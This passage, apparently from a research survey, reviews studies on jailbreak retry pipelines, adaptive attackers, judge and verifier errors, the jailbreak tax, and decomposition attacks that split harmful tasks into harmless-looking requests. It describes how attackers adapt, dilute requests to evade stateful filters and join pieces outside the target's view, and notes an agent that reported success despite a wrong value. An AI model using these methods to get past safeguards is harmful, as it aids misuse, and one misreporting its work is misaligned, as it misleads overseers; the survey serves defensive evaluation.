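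Successful attacks were mostly specific to one target. Jain and colleagues took 62 winning sequences of attempts and sent them again, three times to each model. They worked in 67% of trials against the original target and 12% against the others. Transfer between models was uneven. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Testing with a fixed collection of old attacks can therefore badly underestimate an attacker who adapts to the target, as happened with 12 published defences that adaptive attacks broke.

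An attack's success also depends on the attacker's abilities and software. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team used the same small open model but wrote its own attacking and defending software. Across 18,422 battles, the success rates of the attacking programs differed by up to 23 percentage points.

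### When the target has a record too

Jain and colleagues then let the target see the earlier rounds. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker against all three targets in three scenarios. They also varied whether the attacker's instructions described a series of fresh sessions or one continuing conversation.

| Attacker's instructions written for | Target gets a fresh session each round | Target sees earlier rounds |
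|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions | 57.4% (31 of 54) | 31.5% (17 of 54) |
| A continuing conversation | 3.7% (2 of 54) | 14.8% (8 of 54) |

With the attacker's instructions unchanged, giving the target a memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. When the researchers also changed the instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the rate fell to 14.8%. Part of the drop from 57.4% to 14.8% came from the new instructions, which performed badly even against a target with no memory. With those instructions, the attacker did better against a target with memory than against one without, although the numbers are small. An attacker facing a target with memory would do better to keep the old instructions, so 31.5% is the fairer estimate of the remaining risk.

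Memory also helped the target mainly in one scenario, where it extracts action items from a meeting transcript. The attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18, possibly because several versions of one transcript look suspicious side by side. In the leaked password scenario they fell only from 13 to 11, and in the conference reviewer scenario they stayed at 5. A real service would have to link separate sessions to the same attacker before it could give the target a record of earlier attempts.

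### From leaked secrets to harmful requests

None of this directly tests refusals of harmful requests. Eleven of the 21 scenarios involve instructions or false claims injected into material the target is processing, and six involve leaks of private data. A target can fail these by treating a forged document as genuine or by mistakenly including a password in an example. In one battle, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to share the credentials and then printed the password while explaining how to encode it. Supplying instructions for a weapon is a different kind of failure, and developers train models specifically to avoid it.

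Some of the results in *Adaptive Adversaries* may carry over to refusals, because refusals also depend on wording and context, and replies to harmful requests also contain clues about what went wrong. But an attacker may have less to learn if the target refuses a harmful request because of its content, since rewording does not change what the attacker wants. The most direct evidence comes from older models, on which *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that remembering rejected turns accounted for most of its attack's gain. Extending the results of *Adaptive Adversaries* to refusals in current models is still an inference.

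### A fraud test where adaptation made no difference

*Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of pressure on a model acting as a fraud analyst. The model reads messages from a suspected scammer and must reject them, ask a question or comply. In the single-turn test, it sees only the final message. In the replayed test, it gets a fixed script of up to four messages with growing pressure. In the adaptive test, software rewrites each message after the first based on the model's last action.

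The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini and a very small open model from Alibaba, with 80 results for each kind of pressure. When the models had only the text of the messages, they complied with the scammer in 7.5% of cases under both replayed and adaptive pressure. They also refused about equally early. The share of cases refused by each round, averaged across rounds, was 0.85 for replayed pressure and 0.84 for adaptive pressure, compared with 0.78 for the single-turn test. The multi-round scores are higher partly because the model has more than one chance to refuse.

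But the study's setup limited how much adaptation could help. The attacking software received the model's choice among three actions but not its explanation. Both multi-round attacks began with the same message, which the models rejected in 77.5% of cases. A rejection ended the conversation with no chance to retry, so adapting later messages could change the outcome in only 18 of the 80 cases. The study therefore provides little evidence about retry pipelines, which operate mostly after the first refusal.

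Jiang and colleagues also gave the models a summary of the links between accounts, organisations and messages. Compliance fell to zero under both multi-round attacks, but the models rejected at least 84% of harmless multi-round conversations, up from 36%.

### When repetition does as well

The strongest evidence that feedback doesn't improve an attacker's later attempts comes from an appendix to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The paper tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. An attacker model had ten turns to get a harmful reply to a cyberattack request without triggering the monitor. After each turn, it learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. The test covered 100 requests, with 20 runs of each.

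The researchers compared the results with the expected success of repeating the first turn independently. They estimated each request's chance of success per attempt as the share of its 20 first turns that succeeded. Averaged over the requests, repetition did better than adaptation at every number of turns from two to ten. If anything, this method underestimates repetition, because it treats a request as impossible if all 20 first turns failed. Better instructions for the attacker raised first-turn success from 20% to 26%, but repetition still did better. Adaptation did better only when the attacker also saw successful and failed attempts from other runs, and then by a negligible margin.

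An attacker can do worse with feedback if it keeps adjusting a poor approach when starting over would have produced a better one. The paper does not establish that this happened, but its result shows that feedback does not always help.

When Zhang and colleagues swapped modules between multi-turn attacks, revising failed requests in a separate step helped moderately, but the method for writing requests in the first place mattered more. The two strongest methods wrote each request in light of the conversation so far, so they too may have benefited from the target's replies. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if the attacker could not see the replies at all.

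### When each pattern is likely

Many attacks soon gain little from extra attempts, often because they have already succeeded on most requests. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an automated attack succeeded within ten attempts on every test request to a small open model and on 96% of those to a larger one. Doubling the budget could hardly help there, but stronger models took more attempts to break. The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* shows a similar contrast. Its average success rate on the five open models rose only from 84.4% at 10 queries to 86.8% at 40, while its success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 14% at 5 queries to 31% at 40.

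Returns can also diminish on well-defended models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that most successful attacks on three of Anthropic's models worked within the first one or two steps. As with plain repetition, the easiest requests succeed first, leaving harder ones. Whether the success curve slows or keeps rising therefore doesn't by itself show whether the feedback was useful.

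Different first-attempt success rates probably explain much of the disagreement between the Gemini experiment and *Adaptive Adversaries*. The rate was at least 20% in the Gemini experiment, so repetition alone could quickly succeed on the easier requests. It was about 0.3% in *Adaptive Adversaries*, and 15 independent repetitions at that rate would win less than 5% of battles, which leaves far more room for adaptation to help. But the 0.3% figure is based on only three successes and could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

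The kind of feedback differed too. The Gemini attacker learned whether each attempt had passed two checks, while the attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* could read the target's full replies. Feedback should help most when first attempts rarely work, failures give some clue to their cause, and the attacker is capable enough to use that clue. If first attempts often work, or all failures look alike, retrying without feedback should work about as well, and the retries can run in parallel. This is a prediction, because no experiment here varied these conditions one at a time.

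An attacker can adapt for a few rounds, abandon the run when progress slows, and start again with a different opening. Diminishing returns within one run therefore don't firmly limit what the whole pipeline can achieve.

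## How the verifier's own errors change the result

A retry pipeline acts on its verifier's verdicts, which can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a failed attempt that the verifier marks as a success, and a miss is a success that it marks as a failure. False alarms make a researcher's published success rates too high and give an attacker results that don't work.

### False alarms accumulate too

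Researchers usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any of its N replies. The formula for repeated attempts therefore also applies to false alarms, with the judge's false-alarm rate in place of p. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, then after 100 attempts it will mark as broken about 63% of the requests that received only safe replies.

Real judges can be much worse than that. *ATTCK-R* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on 279 replies. The judge flagged 15 of the 157 harmless replies (9.6%) and missed 18 of the 122 violations (14.8%). If its false flags were independent across attempts, after ten attempts it would have marked as broken 63% of the requests that drew only harmless replies.

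When each request gets a single reply, the judge's false alarms and missed violations partly cancel in the total. If 5% of replies were violations, this judge would flag about 13%. If 39% were, it would flag the right number, and above that it would flag too few. Over many attempts, false alarms matter more, because the judge can miss one violation and still catch a later one, but a single false alarm permanently marks the request as having produced a violation.

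The 63% figures are probably somewhat too high for judges with these average error rates. Most replies in a long run of retries are flat refusals, which are easy to judge. Errors also cluster, since a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request is likely to flag similar replies to it, so the false alarms are concentrated on some requests.

### What this does to published success rates

In its experiment with unchanged requests, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2 7B, an old and small open model. The share of requests that succeeded at least once depended heavily on the check:

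| Check | Requests broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| The reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model with detailed scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

When the model received each request only once, no reply passed any of the three automated checks. Repeating requests therefore did overcome some refusals, but the loosest check more than doubled the number counted. Some of the replies that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

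Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. In the same benchmarking study, an attack that used translation succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by the phrase list and 2.7% when judged by the language model. For one target, 31 of the 50 reviewed replies only translated the request back into English.

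*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that a judge had flagged in attacks on four open models. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful replies from the harmless ones. The sample excluded the plain refusals that judges get right, so that result applies only to hard cases, which are the ones that decide whether a request counts as broken.

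Multiplying by precision can overcorrect when a request has several flagged replies. If each of five replies has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), where two people graded 400 flagged replies, false alarms often affected repeated sampling less than they affected a single attempt. Most of the runs had produced more than one harmful reply.

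These findings are compatible because a few false alarms make little difference to an attack's score when the attack often works. When real successes are rare, a flagged reply is more likely to be a false alarm, so judge errors distort the results most for the models that refuse most reliably. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. People checked the flagged replies in the original best-of-N work, so its success rates do not depend on the judge alone.

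### Five attacks under the same rules

Differences in judges and budgets also make published attacks hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but they can't be meaningfully compared.

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters for five published multi-turn attacks, using the same 159 HarmBench requests as the best-of-N work. They first ran each attack as published, with up to 50 exchanges with the target and the attack's own judge. They then cut the budget to 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

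| Attack | Full budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Full budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack backs up and tries again when a conversation stalls, so it needs a large budget. Foot-in-the-Door barely needed the extra budget, but its success depended on a lenient judge. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Crescendo looks like the weakest attack on GPT-5 in the first column but is the second strongest in the last.

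The three-judge figures also contain errors. If each judge independently missed 15% of real successes, all three would confirm only 61% of them. Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget shrank. The last column ranks the attacks more fairly than the first, but it is a poor estimate of how often they actually succeed against GPT-5.

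### How many of the attacker's results are real

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker's verifier accepts every success but also 1% of failures. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 succeed. The verifier accepts those and about 999 failures, so only about 9% of the accepted results are real successes. Making more attempts produces more successes but leaves that percentage about the same.

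Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a pipeline that hands over one accepted result. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both successful and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. Then:

chance of ending up with a real result = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything in N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the verifier's precision, which N does not affect. In the example, a is 0.1% and s is about 1.1%:

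| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Verifier that accepts 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

Over ten attempts the verifier's errors hardly matter. By 1,000 they determine the outcome.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that retrying can only help so much when the verifier accepts some wrong answers. In their experiments on ordinary programming tasks, the pipeline accepted any program that passed a basic set of tests, and the researchers then ran a much larger set to see whether the program was correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

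The share of false results also grew with more attempts. As with harmful requests, the easy tasks succeeded first, and programs that passed on the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong. In the example, if a harmful request had a 0.01% chance of success per attempt instead of 0.1%, only about 1% of the results the verifier accepted would be real.

When acting on a false positive is harmful, it can be better to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they highlighted, even though making an attempt carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

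An attacker doesn't have to stop at the first accepted result, though. In the example, the verifier narrows 1,000 attempts to about 11 accepted results, of which one is real on average. A second, independent check with the same error rate would raise the share of real results from 9% to 91%.

Asking another judge may not provide an independent check. On a set of maths problems, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting can even lower precision when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, as it did on those maths problems but not on a set of science questions. To sort the 11 results reliably, an attacker needs a different kind of check, such as trying them out.

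### Where trying a result is cheap

Testing software can take very little effort. A pipeline can run a program thousands of times on a machine the attacker controls, and the outcome can be very close to what the attacker wants to know, such as whether the program gets into a copy of the system. Stroebl and colleagues show that software tests are also fallible, since a program can pass a few tests and fail in other conditions. But the attacker can easily add more tests and use each failure to guide the next attempt.

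No pipeline can carry out a claimed biological method. A person would have to do it, which takes a laboratory, materials, skill and time. Testing eleven candidates might take eleven separate projects, and if one failed, it might be unclear whether the method was wrong or the person made a mistake. Reading the text is a poor substitute. Rando and colleagues point out that even people have trouble telling whether dangerous instructions would work unless they are experts. An attacker who needs the model's help is often not an expert.

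Some harmful output doesn't need such a test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that help with a dangerous activity may have to be correct to be useful, but a harassing message can do harm as it stands. A person who wants such a message can read it and judge whether it is good enough.

Breaking the same number of refusals can therefore give an attacker very different results. If a cyberattack request and a biology request both have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, a pipeline with a good task test can find the working program among 1,000 attempts, but for the biology request it can produce only a list of plausible texts. This limits an attacker who relies on the pipeline alone. It limits a trained biologist much less, because they can discard many of the bad candidates by reading them.

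### The jailbreak tax

Even a reply that fully complies may be worse than what the model could have produced without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and found a way to measure it without grading weapon instructions. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past those refusals, and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

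jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only replies that answer the question, so the jailbreak tax is separate from the attack's success rate. A model that normally gets 90% of questions right, but gets only 60% of its answers right when jailbroken, has a tax of one third.

Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation to how often the attack worked. Two of the attacks with the highest tax were TAP and PAIR, a similar automated pipeline that revises a request until the target answers. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, both got past more than 99% of refusals to maths problems reworded with harmful subjects, while attacks on that model lowered accuracy by up to 26%. One likely reason is that the judge in such a pipeline checks whether the target has complied, and nothing else in the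 loop favours a correct answer over a wrong one.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger Llama models as for smaller ones, but newer evidence suggests that stronger models lose less accuracy. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker might.

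The loss also varied a good deal around the average. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task on its own, the loss from a subset of the jailbreaks was 40%. But Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that repeatedly queries a safety filter to find text that gets past it. Further optimisation against the filter did not make the answers worse.

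These tests used harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume the losses would be similar on harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters. Even so, the researchers advise developers not to rely on lost quality when arguing that a model is safe.

The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, protects people less when the attacker can test whether an answer is correct. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 60%, an attacker who can test each answer needs an average of 1.7 compliant replies to get a correct one, instead of 1.1. An attacker who cannot test them has a 40% chance of acting on a wrong answer, and retrying does not reduce that chance.

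## Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests

The attacks described so far try to make the target supply harmful content in a reply. In a decomposition attack, the attacker instead splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers outside the target's view. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the innocent example of someone building a robot who could ask about batteries, motors and sensors in separate conversations, without any single question revealing the robot. If the target answers every request, the attacker never has to overcome a refusal.

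### How decomposition differs from a jailbreak

Whether an attacker rewords a harmful request or works up to it gradually from an innocent conversation, the harmful content still has to appear in a reply. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, point out that a filter on the target's replies could stop much of this. They also distinguish decomposition from payload splitting, which breaks up harmful words so that a filter does not recognise them. In payload splitting the target puts the words back together, so its reply is still harmful, whereas in decomposition the joining happens elsewhere and there may be no harmful reply to catch.

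A judge that reads replies one at a time is therefore of little use for measuring decomposition, because it could report a success rate of zero even though the attacker obtained a working program. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, instead define success by the end product. At each turn, the attacker uses everything received so far to choose a model and a request. The attacker wins if an output passes a fixed test, such as whether it is a program that does the harmful job, and loses after N unsuccessful turns. This is a retry pipeline whose verifier checks the assembled result.

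The verifier matters more here than for a single request, because a split task can fail in more places. Suppose a task has six pieces and each comes back usable 90% of the time, independently of the others. All six are usable only 53% of the time. If the pipeline can test only the assembled result, and repeats everything once after a failure, its chance of success rises to 78%. If it can test each piece and repeat only the ones that failed, again once, the chance is 94%. With n pieces, R attempts at each piece and a chance q that an attempt works:

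chance that every piece works = [1 − (1 − q)^R]^n

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula in which q is the chance that a filter lets a request through, and q can differ between pieces. Retrying each piece raises the chance that the whole task succeeds, whatever causes the failures, as long as no piece has a q of zero.

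### Early experiments with a strong and a weak model

Jones and colleagues combined a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that usually doesn't, using models that are now obsolete. In the manual setting, where a person decided how to split the work, the attacker wanted useful programs that contained a deliberate security hole. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a program without the hole, and the weak model, Llama 2 70B, then added it. Across 300 tasks, Opus alone never succeeded and Llama alone succeeded on 2%, but together they succeeded on 43%. Llama succeeded on only 3% when it did both steps itself, so nearly all of the gain came from the strong model's work.

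Some tasks have no obvious split, so in the automated setting the weak model proposed three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. On 130 hacking scripts, the best pair of models succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for its weak model alone and under 2% for its strong model alone.

The verifier in both settings was GPT-4, which read the code without running it. A language model also wrote the tasks. Jones and colleagues admit that some of them struggled to assess the code without a model's help. The jump from 3% to 43% is probably too large for judging errors to explain, but the smaller gain on hacking scripts is less certain.

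### Questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong

A test can show that decomposition helps an attacker only if the strong model refuses the tasks and the attacker's own model can't do them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that earlier tests failed one of these conditions or the other. For instance, two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset when asked directly. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from that dataset to be more dangerous and more difficult. They kept a question only if three strong models that rarely refuse gave the same answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

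The attacker used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to split each question and work out a final answer from the target's replies. Every attack could make 12 calls to the target per question. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly through decomposition for four of the seven targets, after the researchers had trained Qwen to write better sub-questions.

| Target | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Decomposition |
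|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which resisted them best. It did no better than jailbreaks on models where they worked well. Splitting lowered accuracy on harmless questions that a target would answer directly, so decomposition seems to help by avoiding refusals rather than by improving problem solving.

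The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the direct score is far below the 25% that guessing would earn. When Qwen answered its own sub-questions without a strong model's help, it got about 28% to 33% right, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points to the score the attacker could already get. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the sub-questions, so many of them did not look harmless enough.

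Gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 15 questions. In both subjects, the answer key is based on agreement between models, and picking the right option is much easier than carrying out an attack.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether filters could spot the pieces. They measured how often a filter rated a random piece of a harmful question as more suspicious than a random piece of a harmless one, where 50% is chance. Llama Guard 3, a small open safety filter, scored 60% on decomposed questions and 71% on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 76% and 89%.

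A stateful defence did better. It kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests and had a larger model read them together, which raised that model's score from 71% to 86%. But attackers could dilute their requests with harmless ones. When the defence was set to catch 90% of attackers, 81% to 87% of its alarms were false at every level of dilution tested. The defence also works only if the service can link the requests to one user.

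### Agents that carry out the pieces

An agent can carry out a task itself, whereas a chatbot's answers need someone to act on them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, chat and file storage. The tasks include stealing data, falsifying audit records and committing financial fraud. Each began as a hand-drawn plan in which no single step completes the attack.

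GPT-4o then split the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, an average of six per task. Three guard models, which are filters trained to recognise harmful requests, classified each subtask separately and labelled about 97% of them benign. Some of the splits contain a harmful operation that the wording doesn't reveal, so a benign label doesn't show that a subtask was harmless. If each subtask independently has a 3% chance of being flagged, a task with six has a 17% chance of at least one flag.

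The agents received either the whole task or one subtask at a time. Between subtasks, the conversation was cleared, but the agents' changes to the workplace remained. A task counted as a success only if the result passed every check. Three quarters of the checks used fixed rules, such as whether a particular database row now existed, and the rest used a judge. In the table, a split task is counted as refused if the agent refused at least one subtask.

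| Model running the agent | Refused whole task | Refused split task | Completed whole task | Completed split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
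| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The two most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies. The more capable models refused more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records and attributed the failures to overthinking.

Most failures on split tasks were mistakes in carrying out the work. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of failures, depending on the model. In one case an agent misread a colleague's reply, passed the wrong value to every later step and reported success throughout. The final check caught the error, but the agent did not get another try. A retry pipeline would have allowed one, so the experiment's completion rates are probably lower than a persistent attacker could reach.

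### The argument that filtering single requests cannot work

These experiments support a more general argument:

1. Some harmful tasks consist of parts that ordinary users also ask for.
2. A filter that sees one request at a time must treat identical requests identically, whoever sends them.
3. Refusing those parts to everyone would cost ordinary users too much.
4. The attacker can find such a split and join the answers.
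5. The attacker could not do the task without the strong model's answers.

If all of this is true, the filter lets the parts through, and the attacker gets something the model would have refused to provide.

A filter must treat identical requests identically, but real requests are rarely identical, and an attacker's wording might differ detectably from a harmless user's. To test this, Sun and colleagues collected the pieces of split cyber tasks and generated harmless requests for the same functions. Several monitoring systems could tell both groups from unrelated traffic almost perfectly. Once the researchers had removed an accidental marker from their test data, however, none could tell the attacker's pieces from the harmless requests much better than chance. Better recognition of the requested function would not have helped, because the two groups differed only in how the answers would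 be used.

### Whether the attacker can split the task and join the answers

A person who needs a model's help may not know enough to divide the problem sensibly. Sun and colleagues tested this with 491 programming tasks that two commercial models refused. Their attacker was a mid-sized open model with its refusals removed, which could not complete the tasks alone. It produced a plan for every task, but only 262 plans (53%) led to pieces that worked and fitted together. The attacker had one plan per task and could not retry any piece. The tasks also came with a list of the parts the finished program needed, which a real attacker might have to work out.

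Refusals can also interfere, though their effect varies widely between studies. Liao and colleagues split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and put the questions to eight models. On average, the models answered 90% of the questions without refusal, compared with 48% for GPT-5 in the biology test. GPT-5.2 refused under 2% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19%. Its assembled answers still compared well with those of other models, so a partial refusal can leave the attacker with useful pieces. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright, and its assembled answers were comparatively less useful.

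People can split a harmful task themselves, as the attackers did in a 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. But someone skilled enough to plan the whole attack may need less help with its parts.

### How much the strong model adds

The argument that decomposition is a serious threat depends on the model that refuses being more capable than the models attackers can run without restrictions. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with much larger open models in place of the small Qwen. Qwen2.5-72B got 68% right alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B got 73% with or without GPT-5, and 85% with Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B appeared to gain far more, rising from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but it scored low at the start partly because of its own refusals, which an attacker could remove with modest further training.

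According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. If that continues, an attacker who already has an open-weight model will gain less from a guarded one. Brown and colleagues reply that the guarded model could still help the attacker by running faster, having better tools or being good at different things.

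DecompBench provides little evidence about whether an attacker with an unrestricted model needs to split a harmful task. It tested only one such model on the whole tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that refused none of them but was too weak to complete any. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, completed 53% of the split tasks, so an attacker who removed its refusals might not need to split them.

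Stronger targets seem to give better pieces. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, larger Qwen and Gemma models tended to produce answers that were more useful for the harmful goal once joined. Four language models judged usefulness by comparing the texts, and nobody checked whether the results worked. The study compared the targets only with one another, not with an attacker working without a target.

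The paper offers a theoretical reason for the trend. Suppose that the training data imply some ideal answer to each harmless question, and that joining k such answers would produce something harmful with probability R*. If R is the same probability for the real model's answers, then:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Here Δ is the average distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones. With five questions and a Δ of 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 16 percentage points. Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, so their risk must lie closer to the risk already in the data. If R* is low, a better model's risk must also be low, so the theorem does not imply that risk always rises with size.

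An attacker can also use the strong model's harmless answers as training material. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on a guarded model's answers to questions about harmless chemistry, then tested them on eight chemical-weapons tasks. They measured the share of the gap that this closed:

share of gap closed = (trained model − original model) / (strong model − original model)

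For Llama 3.3 70B, with a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, the share was about 40%. The attacker can then use the trained model without splitting each task or sending the guarded model more requests. Training on harmful answers worked better, so the strong model's safeguards did reduce the gain. The scores come from a language model comparing written procedures. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 88% of pairs, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted.

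### What it would cost to limit the leak

A developer could try to limit how much an attacker learns from all the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues measure this by asking how confident the attacker is in the right answer to a harmful question before and after the attack:

leakage = (confidence after) × log(confidence after / confidence before)

The first factor gives a ninefold rise a higher score when it starts from a higher probability. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores about 0.02. In experiments with biology and chemistry questions, decomposition leaked more on average than the jailbreak PAIR in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Decomposition also set off the safety filter less often.

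The paper then proves what a limit would cost. In its simplest defence, the service returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something useless, such as a blank. To keep the expected leakage from one answer below a limit ε:

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from any one answer)

If the largest leakage is 2 and the limit is 0.1, the service can give a real answer only 5% of the time, and an ordinary user gets 5% of the usual benefit. Leakage also adds up over requests. To keep the total for ten requests within the same limit, the service would have to give real answers only 0.5% of the time, even if the answers leak no more together than they do separately.

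This defence is crude because it treats every request it covers as if it were the most revealing question the best-placed attacker could ask. A second theorem shows that, under any defence that meets the limit, ordinary users can learn less the closer their interests are to the attacker's, though they may still learn a lot about subjects far from the harmful question.

Sun and colleagues measured the trade-off between stopping split tasks and blocking harmless requests, using 91 of their tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. A filter can stop a task by blocking any one indispensable part, so it can choose the part that ordinary users request least. Stopping all 91 tasks this way would block 17.5% of the harmless requests, and stopping a quarter of them would block 2.2%, both above the researchers' limit of 1%.

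So a filter on single requests can stop decomposition if the developer accepts blocking some harmless requests. Those percentages cover only requests that match a part of a harmful task. If one ordinary request in 100 matches, blocking 17.5% of them affects fewer than two requests in every 1,000. The blocks would mostly affect people doing legitimate work in the same field. The researchers generated the harmless requests themselves, so the figures are not estimates for a real service. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows every harmful task in advance and that the attacker cannot work around the missing part.

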